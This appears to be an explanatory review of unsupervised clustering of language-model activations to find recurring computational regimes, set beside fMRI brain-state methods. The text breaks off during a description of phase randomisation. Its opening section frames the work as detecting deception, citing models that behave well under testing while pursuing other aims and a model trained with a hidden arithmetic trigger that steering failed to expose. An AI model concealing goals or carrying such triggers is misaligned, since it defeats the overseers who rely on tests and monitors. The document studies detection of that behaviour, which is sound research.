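# Unsupervised discovery of recurring computational regimes in language models

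## What a computational regime is and how clustering looks for one

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. A computational regime is a way of doing that computation that recurs across many inputs and differs in kind from the model's other ways. Recalling a stored fact might be one regime, guessing another, and deceiving the reader a third. Unsupervised discovery means trying to find such regimes by grouping a model's internal states by similarity, without labels that mark which inputs belong together.

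*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) gives a simple example. A model reads "Astrid Lindgren was born in" and correctly continues with "Sweden". It may have recalled the fact from training, inferred the country from the Swedish-sounding name, or made a lucky guess. The output is the same in all three cases, but the model's internal states may fall into separate groups that an analyst could find without knowing beforehand which answers the model recalled and which it guessed.

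A method that could do this would help check models for deception. Behavioural tests have a known weakness here, because a model may behave well in training and testing while pursuing other aims. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this central to their case for studying internal mechanisms in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. One alternative is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property such as honesty from the model's internal states. But training a probe takes labelled examples, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement is not enough to show deception, because the model may be mistaken.

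Clustering forms groups without labels, but someone has to work out afterwards what each group is. Reading forty answers from a suspicious group is much less work than labelling forty thousand. It doesn't help, though, if the reader cannot tell deception from error in those forty.

### Activations and the residual stream

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sets out: an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the list. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back:

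$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The running list of numbers at each token is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation, or hidden state. In Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers and the model has 32 layers, so a 500-token answer produces 16,000 activations. An analyst can treat each one as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where a regime may appear as a region in which points crowd together.

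Because every block adds to the same list, an activation mixes together much of what the model has computed at that token, including the word itself, its position in the text, the topic of the passage, the likely next words, and perhaps whether the model is recalling or guessing. Clustering methods do not favour the distinction between recalling and guessing over the other information.

### Regimes, features and topics

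Most interpretability research looks for features, which are smaller than regimes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a feature as a direction in activation space that corresponds to an interpretable concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it more generally as a single number extracted from an activation. In the simplest case, that number is how far the activation extends along one direction. A feature can vary by degree, and many features can be present at the same token.

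A model would be in only one regime at a time, and a change of regime would alter many features together. A single feature can still help distinguish regimes. Suppose recall and guesswork differ along one direction. If activations cluster at both ends with few in between, the direction is a feature and the two clusters are candidate regimes. If activations are spread evenly, the direction represents degrees of confidence rather than separate regimes.

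A regime is easy to confuse with a topic, meaning what the text is about. A model can use the same regime to recall a novelist's birthplace and the boiling point of ethanol, even though the topics differ. It can also recall one novelist's birthplace but guess another's, which are different regimes on the same topic. A clustering that separates the novelists from ethanol has therefore sorted by topic, even if the clusters are well separated.

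People suspect that models have modes partly from using them. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) remark that models "often feel like hybrid organisms", with several behaviours or modes that may perform the same task in different ways, and they note that a model's behaviour depends strongly on the style of the prompt. Their experiments give this some support. They searched, without labels, for vectors that change a model's later activations as much as possible when added to the residual stream at an early layer. Qwen-1.8B, a small model from Alibaba, solved 11% of a set of arithmetic problems when the prompt led it to answer at once. Adding one vector, which they found using a single prompt, made the model write out its working and raised its accuracy to 63%.

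So a small push can move a model to a different way of doing a sum. This doesn't show that the model's ordinary activations fall into groups, because the push may produce activations that never occur without it. The search also missed a subtler behavior. The researchers had trained the model to multiply instead of add whenever two of the numbers were 4 and 2, and no vector they found exposed this. A hidden regime worth worrying about might well look more like this trained behavior than like the different way of doing a sum.

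### The procedure

To cluster activations, an analyst first chooses whether to cluster tokens, sentences or whole answers. For sentences and answers, the analyst usually averages the activations over the tokens or keeps only those of the last token. This choice limits what clustering can find. If the model guesses at a single token, such as the name of a country, averaging over a 200-token answer may hide the guess. The choice of layer also matters. Mack and Turner work from the hypothesis that early layers compute basic meanings, middle layers hold something like a plan, and final layers settle the concrete tokens. If so, the middle layers would be the natural place to look for a way of computing.

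Next the analyst reduces the number of dimensions, commonly with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the points vary most. This helps because describing the shape of one bell-shaped cloud takes about 8.4 million numbers in 4,096 dimensions, but only 55 in ten. But the directions of greatest variation may not be the ones that separate the groups. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, shows posts from five internet newsgroups after a standard reduction to two dimensions. The points form a cone, and the reduction has destroyed the information that could have distinguished the newsgroups.

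Then comes the clustering itself, most often with k-means. The method looks for K centres that make the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre as small as possible:

$$\text{SSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{k} \lVert x_i - c_k \rVert^2$$

Here the $x_i$ are the N activations and the $c_k$ are the centres. The standard algorithm starts with K guesses at the centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The result can depend on the initial guesses, so analysts run the algorithm several times and keep the best result. The algorithm always stops and always returns exactly K clusters, which Schubert calls a false suggestion of success.

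A Gaussian mixture is a more flexible relative. It treats the data as draws from K bell-shaped clouds, so that the density of points at x is

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of points that come from cloud k, $\mu_k$ is the cloud's centre and $\Sigma_k$ its shape. Clouds can be long and thin or small and dense, and a point can belong 70% to one and 30% to another. If all the clouds are round and of one size, and that size shrinks towards zero, the mixture turns into k-means.

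Both methods ignore order, so shuffling the tokens of an answer doesn't change the clusters. A switching model uses the order. It assumes that a hidden state, which can change from step to step, determines which rule governs the next step, and it estimates the rules and the probabilities of switching together. Neuroscientists apply both clustering and switching models to brain scans, and call the recurring patterns brain states. In *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues (2025) note that a switching model can favour states that last, and so makes fewer spurious jumps than plain clustering. The analyst must still choose the number of states.

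The last steps are to name the clusters and test them, and the literature gives naming more attention than it deserves. For example, *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) fits a Gaussian mixture with K = 4 to data from models' reasoning, then interprets the four components as phases such as systematic decomposition, answer synthesis and failure loops. But a mixture with K = 4 produces four components whether or not the language model has four ways of reasoning.

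### Choosing K

The elbow rule, one of three common rules for choosing K, plots the SSE against K. The SSE always falls as K grows, because an extra centre can only reduce it, so the analyst looks for the bend where the gain from another centre levels off. Schubert drew such plots for toy data with three clear groups, for evenly scattered points and for a single bell-shaped cloud, and the three plots look much alike, including the bend.

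The silhouette compares each point's average distance to its own cluster, $a_i$, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, $b_i$:

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

Values near 1 mean that a point sits well inside its cluster, and values near 0 mean that it lies on a border. The analyst chooses the K with the highest average. This rule can never lead to K = 1, because it needs a second cluster for comparison.

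BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, weighs fit against complexity. With m the number of adjustable parameters, N the number of points and L the probability that the fitted model gives to the data, the best K has the lowest value of

$$\text{BIC} = m \ln N - 2 \ln L$$

This rule can return one cluster, and it did on Schubert's single bell-shaped cloud, where the silhouette returned 3. On the same cloud, two automated versions of the elbow rule returned 3 and 6 when the search stopped at 10 clusters, and both returned 21 when it ran to 25.

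BIC is a reasonable choice for clouds that really are bell-shaped, but there is no reason to expect activations to have that shape. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that when the true groups differ even slightly from the assumed shape, the probability of any particular number of components goes to zero as the data grow, because the method keeps adding components to patch the misfit. If the analyst sets an upper limit on K, the estimate typically settles at the limit. The theorem is about fully Bayesian mixtures, but BIC approximates the same kind of calculation, so we should expect it to keep adding components too. This problem matters more for language models than for most subjects, since an analyst can produce another million activations overnight.

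### Two clusters from one bell curve

How convincing a cluster can look where none exists is easiest to see in one dimension. Take a single variable with a standard normal distribution: one symmetrical hump, mean 0, variance 1. Run k-means with K = 2. By symmetry the split falls at zero, and the centre of the upper half is the mean of the positive values,

$$2\int_0^\infty x\,\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80$$

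with the other centre at −0.80. Within each half the average of x² is still 1, so the variance around the half's own centre is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. The two clusters have "explained" 64% of the variance, and there are no groups. With three clusters the best split explains 81%, and with four 88%. Plotted against K, those figures make a respectable elbow at two.

Names for the two clusters can seem accurate even when no gap separates them. Suppose the variable is the model's confidence in its answer. The upper cluster will then contain more correct answers than the lower one, an analyst will call them "recall" and "guessing", and a table of accuracies will seem to support the names. But the density of points is 0.40 at zero, where the clusters meet, and 0.29 at their two centres, so the data are densest at the supposed gap between the regimes.

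In more dimensions the same thing happens more quietly. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, proved that the best two-way split of a single bell-shaped cloud leaves this share of the variance unexplained:

$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

The λs are the variances along the cloud's principal axes, and λ₁ is the largest. If the cloud has ten equally wide axes, the split explains 6% of the variance. If the analyst has reduced the data to two dimensions and the first carries three quarters of the variance, the split explains 48%. Nearly everyone reduces dimensions before clustering, and this can make a split look better even when the data has no clusters.

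### What a cluster can be, and how to tell

A cluster of activations may be a distinct mode of computing, with few points between it and its neighbours. It may instead be a slice of a continuum, like one half of a bell curve. It may also reflect the subject matter of the text or a nuisance variable, which affects the measurements but isn't what is being studied, such as head motion in a brain scanner or the length of a text.

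Dividing data into groups can be useful even when no gaps separate them. In *Clustering strategy and method selection*, Hennig (2015) distinguishes "realist" clustering, which aims to discover groups that exist, from "constructive" clustering, which divides data because the division is useful. Someone who wants to flag the least confident fifth of a model's answers doesn't need a gap at the cutoff. The claim that a model has regimes is a realist claim, and k-means is an odd choice for investigating it because, as Hennig points out, the method gives little weight to whether gaps separate the clusters. It also tends to produce clusters of roughly equal size, so a deceptive regime that appeared in one answer out of ten thousand would most likely end up inside a larger cluster.

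Hennig also warns that data alone will not show which structure is real. The researcher has to decide what would count as real and then check for it. Researchers can do most of this by asking five questions, which apply to both brain states and language models.

1. Does K matter? A finding that holds at K = 4 and dissolves at K = 5 is a finding about the number 4. The risk is plain in a neighbouring field, the study of how alike different models' answers are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a published claim that models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters. Across twelve topics, every clustering method selected more than two. When a language model instead labelled 750 of the metaphors by the image they used, the result was one dominant image and a long tail of rarer ones.

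2. Does the result replicate on fresh inputs, with other starting guesses, in other models? Failure counts heavily against a claim. Success counts for less than people tend to assume, because the split bell curve replicates perfectly: every large new sample puts the centres back at plus and minus 0.80.

3. Do nuisance variables explain it? If text length or the identity of the current word predicts which cluster an activation falls in, the analyst should compare texts of equal length, or the same word in different places, and see whether the clusters survive. Subject matter calls for the same treatment.

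4. Does surrogate data reproduce it? Surrogate data are artificial data that keep chosen statistics of the real data but contain no switching between states. If they yield equally good clusters, the clusters are no evidence of regimes. Huang and colleagues use a single bell-shaped cloud as the comparison, and they are frank about its limits. Evenly spread or heavy-tailed data can fail to match the cloud without containing any groups, so passing this test rules out one dull explanation and leaves others standing.

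5. Does an intervention confirm it? An analyst can change a model's activations while it runs, moving them from the "guessing" cluster towards the "recall" cluster, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Researchers who study brains can rarely do anything so exact, and they can never rerun the same brain from the same starting point. Even here a continuum can pass for a pair of modes, since pushing a model along a scale of confidence will change its answers too. An abrupt flip at some strength of push would be better evidence for modes than a steady drift. It would not be conclusive, because a model has to settle on one token at a time, and that last step can make a gradual change inside look sudden from outside.

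## Connectivity states in resting fMRI and the choice of how many

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records an image of the whole brain every second or two. It measures blood oxygen, which follows the activity of nearby neurons with a delay of a few seconds. Breathing, heartbeat and head movement also affect the measurement. In a resting scan, the person lies in the scanner without a task for five to thirty minutes.

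Without a task there is no baseline, so the average signal in a brain region means little by itself. *Dynamic Functional Connectivity* (Ahrends and Vidaurre, 2023) explains that this is one reason researchers use functional connectivity, the correlation over time between signals from different regions. Calculating it over a whole scan gives one number for each pair of regions, and shuffling the images would not change that number. The brain states in this section are patterns of correlation that come and go within the scan, so they depend on the order of the images.

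### From a scan to a set of states

The most cited method for finding such states comes from *Tracking whole-brain connectivity dynamics in the resting state* (Allen, Damaraju and colleagues, 2014), which analysed scans of 405 young adults. Independent component analysis first reduced each image to the activity of a set of brain networks. A sliding window then turned each scan into a series of correlation matrices, and k-means grouped the matrices into states.

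Abrol, Damaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability of time-varying connectivity patterns in large resting state fMRI samples*, ran the same recipe on thousands of scans, and their numbers make the steps concrete. Each scan had 150 images, nearly always two seconds apart, or five minutes in all. They kept 37 networks, which form 666 pairs. They then took a window of 30 images, one minute long, and computed the correlation for every pair inside it:

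$$r_{ij}(t)=\frac{\sum_s w_{s-t}\,(x_i(s)-\bar x_i)(x_j(s)-\bar x_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_s w_{s-t}(x_i(s)-\bar x_i)^2\;\sum_s w_{s-t}(x_j(s)-\bar x_j)^2}}$$

Here $x_i(s)$ is the signal of network i in image s, $\bar x_i$ is its average in the window, and the weights $w$ taper off towards the window's edges. Moving the window one image at a time gave 120 windows per person. Each window is a point in a 666-dimensional space, so a group of 250 people gives 30,000 points, which k-means clusters without regard to which person they came from.

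To find good starting centres for k-means, Abrol and colleagues first clustered only each person's "exemplars", the windows in which the correlations varied more from pair to pair than they did in neighbouring windows. They then clustered all the windows, starting from those centres, and repeated both stages 150 times to avoid a poor solution.

Every window now has a state, so each person's scan becomes a sequence such as 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 1. Researchers summarise the sequence in a few numbers. Fractional occupancy is the share of windows in a state. Dwell time is the average length of an unbroken visit. The transition probabilities record how often one state follows another:

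$$P_{k\ell} = \frac{\text{number of steps from state } k \text{ to state } \ell}{\text{number of steps that start in state } k}$$

In Abrol and colleagues' data, the most common state took up 39.5% of the time, and a person in any state was very likely to still be in it at the next step. The overlap between windows guarantees much of this persistence, because neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 images. When a person appears to visit four states in a five-minute scan, the evidence comes from only five non-overlapping one-minute windows.

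The window length is a compromise, because a longer window blurs short-lived patterns and a shorter one makes each correlation noisier. Allen and colleagues used 44 seconds, which Torabi, Mitsis and Poline (2024) later copied in *On the variability of dynamic functional connectivity assessment methods*. *Brain network integration dynamics are associated with loss and recovery of consciousness*, a study of anaesthesia, cites a recommended range of 30 to 60 seconds. With 22 independent images, a correlation whose true value is zero would still scatter by about 0.2 either way, and the scatter is worse in practice because successive brain images are not independent.

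### How researchers choose K

Allen and colleagues used seven states, and *Functional connectivity dynamics slow with descent from wakefulness to sleep* used seven because they had. The later study subtracted each person's average connectivity before clustering, however, and its states differed markedly from the originals. It also tried other values of K, and its results were largely unchanged.

Abrol and colleagues used the elbow rule, comparing the spread within clusters to the spread outside them, and ran the procedure ten times on each of 28 groups of people. The bend came at five clusters in 241 of the 280 runs. This result is very consistent, but Schubert's toy plots had a similar bend for data with no clusters, and a bend of that kind would recur in every large sample.

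*Acupuncture Alters Brain's Dynamic Functional Network Connectivity in Stroke Patients* also used the elbow rule and found three states. *Mindfulness meditation increases default mode, salience, and central executive network connectivity* used two other criteria, the silhouette and the gap statistic, and found five. The gap statistic compares the tightness of the clusters with the tightness k-means achieves on artificial data that has no clusters, so unlike the silhouette it can in principle select a single cluster.

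Another common criterion is the Davies–Bouldin index. For each cluster it finds the neighbour from which the cluster is hardest to tell apart, and then averages over clusters:

$$DB=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{\ell\neq k}\frac{\sigma_k+\sigma_\ell}{d_{k\ell}}$$

Each σ is the average distance of a cluster's points from its centre, and $d_{k\ell}$ is the distance between two centres. Analysts pick the K with the lowest index value. Like the silhouette, the index can never select a single cluster.

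Sometimes researchers choose the number of states from theory. *Altered integrated and segregated states in cocaine use disorder* used the familiar 44-second window but set K to two, with one state in which brain regions connect widely across networks and one in which they connect mostly within their own. It clustered a summary of each window's network structure instead of the correlations themselves.

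Published estimates of the number of states range from two to seven for k-means, and up to 12 or more for the hidden Markov models discussed below. Some of that spread is harmless, because the studies differ in their participants, in how they divide up the brain and in what they cluster, and a finer description can be as valid as a coarse one. But a bend in a curve is not enough to support a claim that the resting brain has five states, and Torabi and colleagues say that the field has no consensus on the number.

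### What changes when K changes

Abrol and colleagues repeated their clustering with every number of states, K, from 2 to 10 and found that the average state maps were similar across values of K. Raising K mostly divides existing states. Their fifth state, for example, looked like a mixture of states 1 and 2, and it replicated least well.

Timing measures are more sensitive than the maps to the number of states. Suppose a person spends 20 windows in a row in state 1, and adding a cluster centre moves the middle four windows to a new state. The single visit of 20 windows becomes two visits of eight, separated by a visit of four to the new state. Mean dwell time in state 1 falls from 20 windows to eight, its occupancy drops by a fifth, and two transitions appear, although the person's brain activity is the same. A comparison of dwell times between patients and healthy people can also change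 with the number of states if one group spends more time near the new boundary.

In *State-transition dynamics of resting-state functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, Islam, Khanra and colleagues (2023) found that visits to a state got shorter as the number of states increased. They clustered the activity in single images rather than correlations in windows, so overlap between windows could not lengthen the visits. The average visit lasted 3.3 images with four states, 2.5 with seven and 2.2 with ten. At 2.2 seconds per image, the average fell from about seven seconds to under five.

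Those visits are also far shorter than a one-minute window. The comparison is loose because activity and connectivity differ, but if connectivity changed that fast, the standard pipeline would average over several states and output the blend as a single state.

The quality scores are little help in choosing among these descriptions. Islam and colleagues measured how closely each image's pattern matches the centre of its state. For k-means, the score was about 70% with four states and 77% with seven, and it kept rising up to ten states, but it would rise in the same way if the patterns formed a continuum.

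### Do the states come back?

"Reliable" can mean that a new group of people yields the same average maps, that one person gets the same values on two days, or that two methods agree about the same scans. A set of states can be reliable in one sense and unreliable in another, and papers do not always make clear which they tested.

#### The same maps in new people

There is strong evidence that connectivity states replicate across groups of people. Abrol and colleagues discarded 396 of 7,500 scans that failed a quality check and divided 7,000 of the rest into 28 age-matched groups of 250 people. They ran the whole pipeline separately on each group, including the step that finds the networks, then matched the states across groups and correlated their maps. For four of the five states, at least three quarters of the correlations between pairs of groups were above 0.8. The fifth state varied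 much more.

The sample mixed patients with healthy people, aged 13 to 75, which should have made replication harder, but other choices made it easier. Nearly all the scans came from two sites that used the same scanner model and settings. The researchers also kept only the 37 of 61 networks that matched best across groups, which removed the least repeatable parts of the brain's signal before any clustering.

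They also plotted the exemplar windows on a flat map with t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours together. States 1 to 4 occupied distinct regions that touched one another. This is weak evidence of separate states, because slices of a continuum would also touch. They had also chosen the exemplars for their strong patterns, so the map leaves out many in-between windows that would fill any gaps.

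The study establishes that the average maps are stable across large groups analysed in this way. If you split a bell curve in two, the average of each half would be stable in the same sense, even though the data form a single group. Replication cannot show whether these states come from chance, head motion or drowsiness.

#### The same values for one person on two days

A clinical test would need measures that are stable within each patient, as well as stable group averages. If a patient's dwell times vary from one day to the next as much as they differ from another person's, they are no use for diagnosis.

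Islam and colleagues tested this with scans from the Midnight Scan Club, a project that scanned ten people for half an hour on each of ten nights. They tried seven clustering methods, including k-means and a Gaussian mixture, and went on with the three that fitted best. They found states separately in every session, matched them between sessions, and compared five properties: the states' centres, coverage (their name for fractional occupancy), how often each state appeared, how long it lasted, and the transition probabilities. For each property they computed a ratio:

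$$ND = \frac{\text{average difference between sessions of different people}}{\text{average difference between sessions of the same person}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that a person's sessions resemble each other more than they resemble other people's sessions. The researchers shuffled the sessions among people 10,000 times to see how large a ratio chance could produce.

Three methods, nine values of K and five properties made 135 tests, of which 126 gave p-values below 0.05. All nine failures concerned coverage, and the other properties, including centres, passed every time. The choice of K made no notable difference. Tests on the whole brain, and on 87 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of scans, gave similar or stronger results, and coverage was again the weakest property.

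These p-values show that one person's sessions are more alike on average than different people's sessions, but they don't measure how large the difference is, and Islam and colleagues note that it often looked subtle. They also excluded two of the ten participants, one who had fallen asleep and moved a lot, and another whose results had varied unusually from session to session in the team's earlier work. Excluding someone for that second reason makes a test of consistency between sessions easier to pass.

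Islam and colleagues clustered activity, so their result does not automatically apply to the connectivity states of Allen and colleagues. They cite earlier work in which changing connectivity was less repeatable within a person than connectivity averaged over the whole scan. A person's scans can also be similar from night to night because that person always fidgets.

#### The same answer from two methods

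The field does worst on agreement between methods. Torabi and colleagues ran seven common methods on scans of 395 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project. Five of the methods assume a fixed set of recurring states, and the researchers set the number of states, K, to 12 for all five so that differences in K could not explain any disagreement. The other two, including the plain sliding window, let connectivity vary freely. The researchers converted all the results to the same format, a correlation matrix for each of 38 moments in the scan, and compared the methods pair by pair.

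The rank correlation between pairs of methods averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The methods fell into three families. The first contained sliding windows with k-means and two kinds of hidden Markov model, which gave similar results. The second contained two methods that cluster or decompose single images, ignoring their order. The third contained the two methods without states.

To judge whether the disagreement was large, Torabi and colleagues compared it with the change in connectivity over time, which the methods are meant to measure. For each connection, they computed how much its estimated strength varied between methods at one moment and how much it varied over time within one method. The ratio of the two variances averaged 0.95, so changing the method alters the estimate about as much as moving to another moment in the scan. The variance between methods was 0.90 of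 the variance between people, so changing the person alters the estimate only slightly more than changing the method.

Some of these methods start from activity and others from correlations, so arguably they were never meant to agree. This difference probably accounts for part of the low average agreement. But researchers use all of the methods to draw conclusions about changing connectivity, mostly one at a time. Of 62 studies that Torabi and colleagues reviewed, only four used more than one method.

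Even methods in the same family can agree on the maps but disagree about timing. The sliding-window clusters and one of the hidden Markov models had a relatively high overall similarity. When Torabi and colleagues shuffled the time points of the scan, keeping the share of time in each state the same, the similarity did not change significantly, so the two methods had found similar patterns of connectivity without agreeing on when they occurred. This is a serious failure for a study of regimes, because the point of finding a regime is to know when the system is in it.

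### Hidden Markov models and their repeated fits

A hidden Markov model, the main alternative to windows and k-means, is a switching model of the kind described earlier. At each image the brain is in one of K hidden states, and the state determines how the signals vary together. In the version that Alonso and Vidaurre (2023), in *Toward stability of dynamic FC estimates in neuroimaging and electrophysiology*, used, the signals $X_t$ at time t follow a bell-shaped cloud centred on zero, with a shape that belongs to the current state $S_t$:

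$$X_t \mid S_t = k \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_k), \qquad P(S_t = k \mid S_{t-1} = \ell) = \theta_{k\ell}$$

The matrix $\Sigma_k$ is the state's connectivity pattern. The θs are the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and they depend only on the current state, not on how long it has lasted. The model doesn't require a choice of window, and it can place a switch at any image. It estimates each state's connectivity from all the images assigned to that state, across everyone in the sample, which is far more data than a single window holds.

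Alonso and Vidaurre used 12 states, as Vidaurre had in 2017, and they say this was a practical choice, not one based on any known fact about the brain. *Altered brain dynamics in post-stroke cognitive and motor dysfunction* tested every number from 2 to 15 and chose five, mainly by free energy, a score similar in purpose to BIC. The acupuncture study, also of stroke patients, used k-means with three states.

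As with k-means, the result of a fit can depend on its random starting guess. Early proponents of the method said little about this. Vidaurre, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering dynamic brain networks from big data in rest and task*, extended the model to thousands of people and described the resulting networks as very reproducible.

Alonso and Vidaurre measured how much the results vary from run to run by fitting the same model to the same data 1,000 times. The data came from 100 people in the Human Connectome Project, each with four 15-minute scans, for a total of 480,000 images reduced to 25 networks. For every two fits, they matched the states to maximise overlap, which is roughly the share of time that both fits assign to the same state. The overlap ranged from 0.36 to 0.99 and averaged 0.59. Unrelated fits would score not far above 1/12, so the fits had clearly found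 something in common. Still, two researchers with identical data and software would typically disagree on the brain's state about 40% of the time.

The problem persisted with fewer states. Alonso and Vidaurre also fitted recordings from ten people made with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of neural activity. With six states the average overlap was 0.65, and with 12 the fits were considerably more variable.

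The usual remedy is to fit the model several times, often 10 or 20, and keep the fit with the lowest free energy. That was far too few for the fMRI data. Alonso and Vidaurre repeated this procedure eight times, and even when they chose the best of hundreds of fits each time, some pairs of chosen fits overlapped by 0.93 and others by less than 0.7. At eight minutes a fit, 500 fits take 66 hours.

Their alternative pools the fits by grouping the state time courses from all of them that rise and fall together, then averaging each group into one new state. With 50 fits, the overlap between repetitions exceeded 0.84, and it levelled off at about 0.89. On the magnetoencephalography data, choosing the best fit worked about as well and held up better in ten new people. Every state from the best fit had a close counterpart in the new group, whereas one of the pooled states had none.

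Pooling is sensible, but some of the stability it adds comes from averaging alone. An average over many random fits varies less as the number of fits grows, even if the fits disagree with one another as much as before. The averaged state may not appear in any single fit.

Another approach is to accept that fits vary and combine many of them. *Stable between‐subject statistical inference from unstable within‐subject functional connectivity estimates* (Vidaurre, Woolrich and colleagues, 2018) does this when testing whether brain connectivity relates to behaviour, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on a single run. More data also helps. *Canonical Hidden Markov Model Networks for studying M/EEG* fits models with 4 to 16 states to an especially large set of electrical and magnetic recordings. It reports that repeated fits consistently converged on very similar answers, though it still kept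 the best of five.

A fit can also be stable because it doesn't capture change within a scan. People differ in their average connectivity, and those differences can be larger than the changes during one person's scan. Ahrends and Vidaurre warn that the model may then assign each person to one state for the whole scan, so that the states reflect differences between people. Fractional occupancy reveals this quickly because one state will take up nearly all of each scan. The pooled data will still contain several states with different maps, and the maps may replicate well. According to *Data and model considerations for estimating time-varying functional connectivity in fMRI*, Gaussian mixtures fitted to connectivity can probably fail in the same way.

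## Whether those brain states are chance, head motion or drowsiness

Connectivity states that replicate across thousands of scans could still come from something other than a change in how the brain works. Laumann, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *On the Stability of BOLD fMRI Correlations*, argued that such states mostly do. (BOLD is the blood-oxygen signal that fMRI measures.) Using simulations and several sets of scans, they confirmed that giving people a task changes the correlations between brain regions. But they attributed most of the apparent change at rest to sampling variability, the scatter in any statistic computed from a small amount of data. They attributed the largest part of the remainder to head motion, and a further part to drifting in and out of sleep. They concluded that, apart from these effects, a single set of correlations may be enough to describe the resting brain.

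Researchers generated artificial recordings whose true correlations never changed, then windowed and clustered them as they would real scans. *Resting-State fMRI Dynamics and Null Models* (Miller, Abrol and colleagues, 2018) disputes their conclusion but reports that the clusters from the artificial data were nearly indistinguishable from those from real brains.

### How far a correlation strays by chance

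The familiar 44-second window holds 22 images if the scanner takes one every two seconds. Suppose that two regions have a true correlation of 0.30 throughout the scan. To find how much the measured value will vary from window to window, statisticians use Fisher's transformation, which makes the scatter roughly bell-shaped and gives it a known width:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

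With 22 independent images, the standard error of z is 1/√19, or about 0.23. A correlation of 0.30 becomes z = 0.31, and 95% of windows fall within 1.96 standard errors of that, which corresponds to correlations from −0.14 to 0.64. The two regions will seem unrelated in one window and closely linked in another, even though their connection has not changed.

In practice the range is wider, because each image partly repeats the one before. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) describe a correction that divides the number of images by a factor summed over delays in both directions. For two signals with no true relation to each other it comes to

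$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_k \rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)}$$

where $\rho_x(k)$ is the correlation between signal x and itself k images earlier. If that correlation is 0.6 at one image, 0.36 at two and so on, the sum is about 2.1, and 22 images are worth only ten. The range for a constant correlation of 0.30 then widens to roughly −0.39 to 0.77.

Real recordings are probably worse than that. In *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity*, Laumann, Snyder and Gratton (2024) simulated pairs of signals with the frequencies of real fMRI and a fixed correlation, 1,000 times for each correlation. With less than two minutes of data, the 95% ranges for true correlations of 0.1 and 0.7 overlapped. Separating 0.1 from 0.3 took about 50 minutes. The ordinary formula requires about 350 independent samples to separate those two, which implies one independent sample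 every eight or nine seconds, or only about five in a 44-second window. The exact number depends on how the data are filtered, but no common filter would yield enough samples in a window that short.

Measuring how a correlation changes over time is harder than measuring the correlation itself. A correlation multiplies two signals together, so it involves the signal to the second power, and the variance of a correlation over time involves the fourth. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton show in a second simulation that uncertainty grows with the power. They estimate that reliable sliding-window measures need at least about ten minutes of data, and possibly more. In their survey of 204 papers from 2022 and the first half of 2023, the median study had eight minutes per person.

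One might expect clustering to average this noise away, since k-means draws on hundreds of pairs of regions and tens of thousands of windows. It would if the errors in different pairs were independent, but they move together. Let $z_i$ be the signal of region i, scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The product $z_i z_j$ varies from moment to moment, and its average is the correlation $r_{ij}$. For bell-shaped signals with fixed correlations,

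$$\text{cov}(z_i z_j,\; z_k z_l) = r_{ik}r_{jl} + r_{il}r_{jk}$$

Every term on the right side of the formula is an ordinary whole-scan correlation. If regions A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.1 with region C, the formula gives a correlation of 0.8 between the A–C product and the B–C product. When chance makes A appear linked to C, B usually appears linked too, so an analyst sees the two regions join C and leave it together. The pattern recurs in every large sample because it comes from the fixed correlations.

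*Edge-centric* studies avoid windows by tracking the product of each pair of brain regions' signals from image to image. They attracted interest because a few moments of strong joint activity seemed to produce most of a person's connectivity. *A mathematical perspective on edge-centric brain functional connectivity* (2021) derives the main findings, including those moments, from the whole-scan correlations alone, under an assumption that ignores the order of the images. In scans from the Human Connectome Project, the whole-scan correlations explained most of the variation. Edge-centric studies therefore share the problem found with sliding windows.

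### Building recordings without states

Researchers cannot use a formula for one pair of regions to predict what a whole pipeline of windows, exemplars and k-means will produce by chance, so they make surrogate data and run the pipeline on it. The most common method for making the data is phase randomisation.

1. Use a Fourier transform to split each region's signal into waves of different frequencies. Each wave has an amplitude, A, and a phase, θ, which fixes when its peaks come.

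2. Draw one random angle φ for each frequency.

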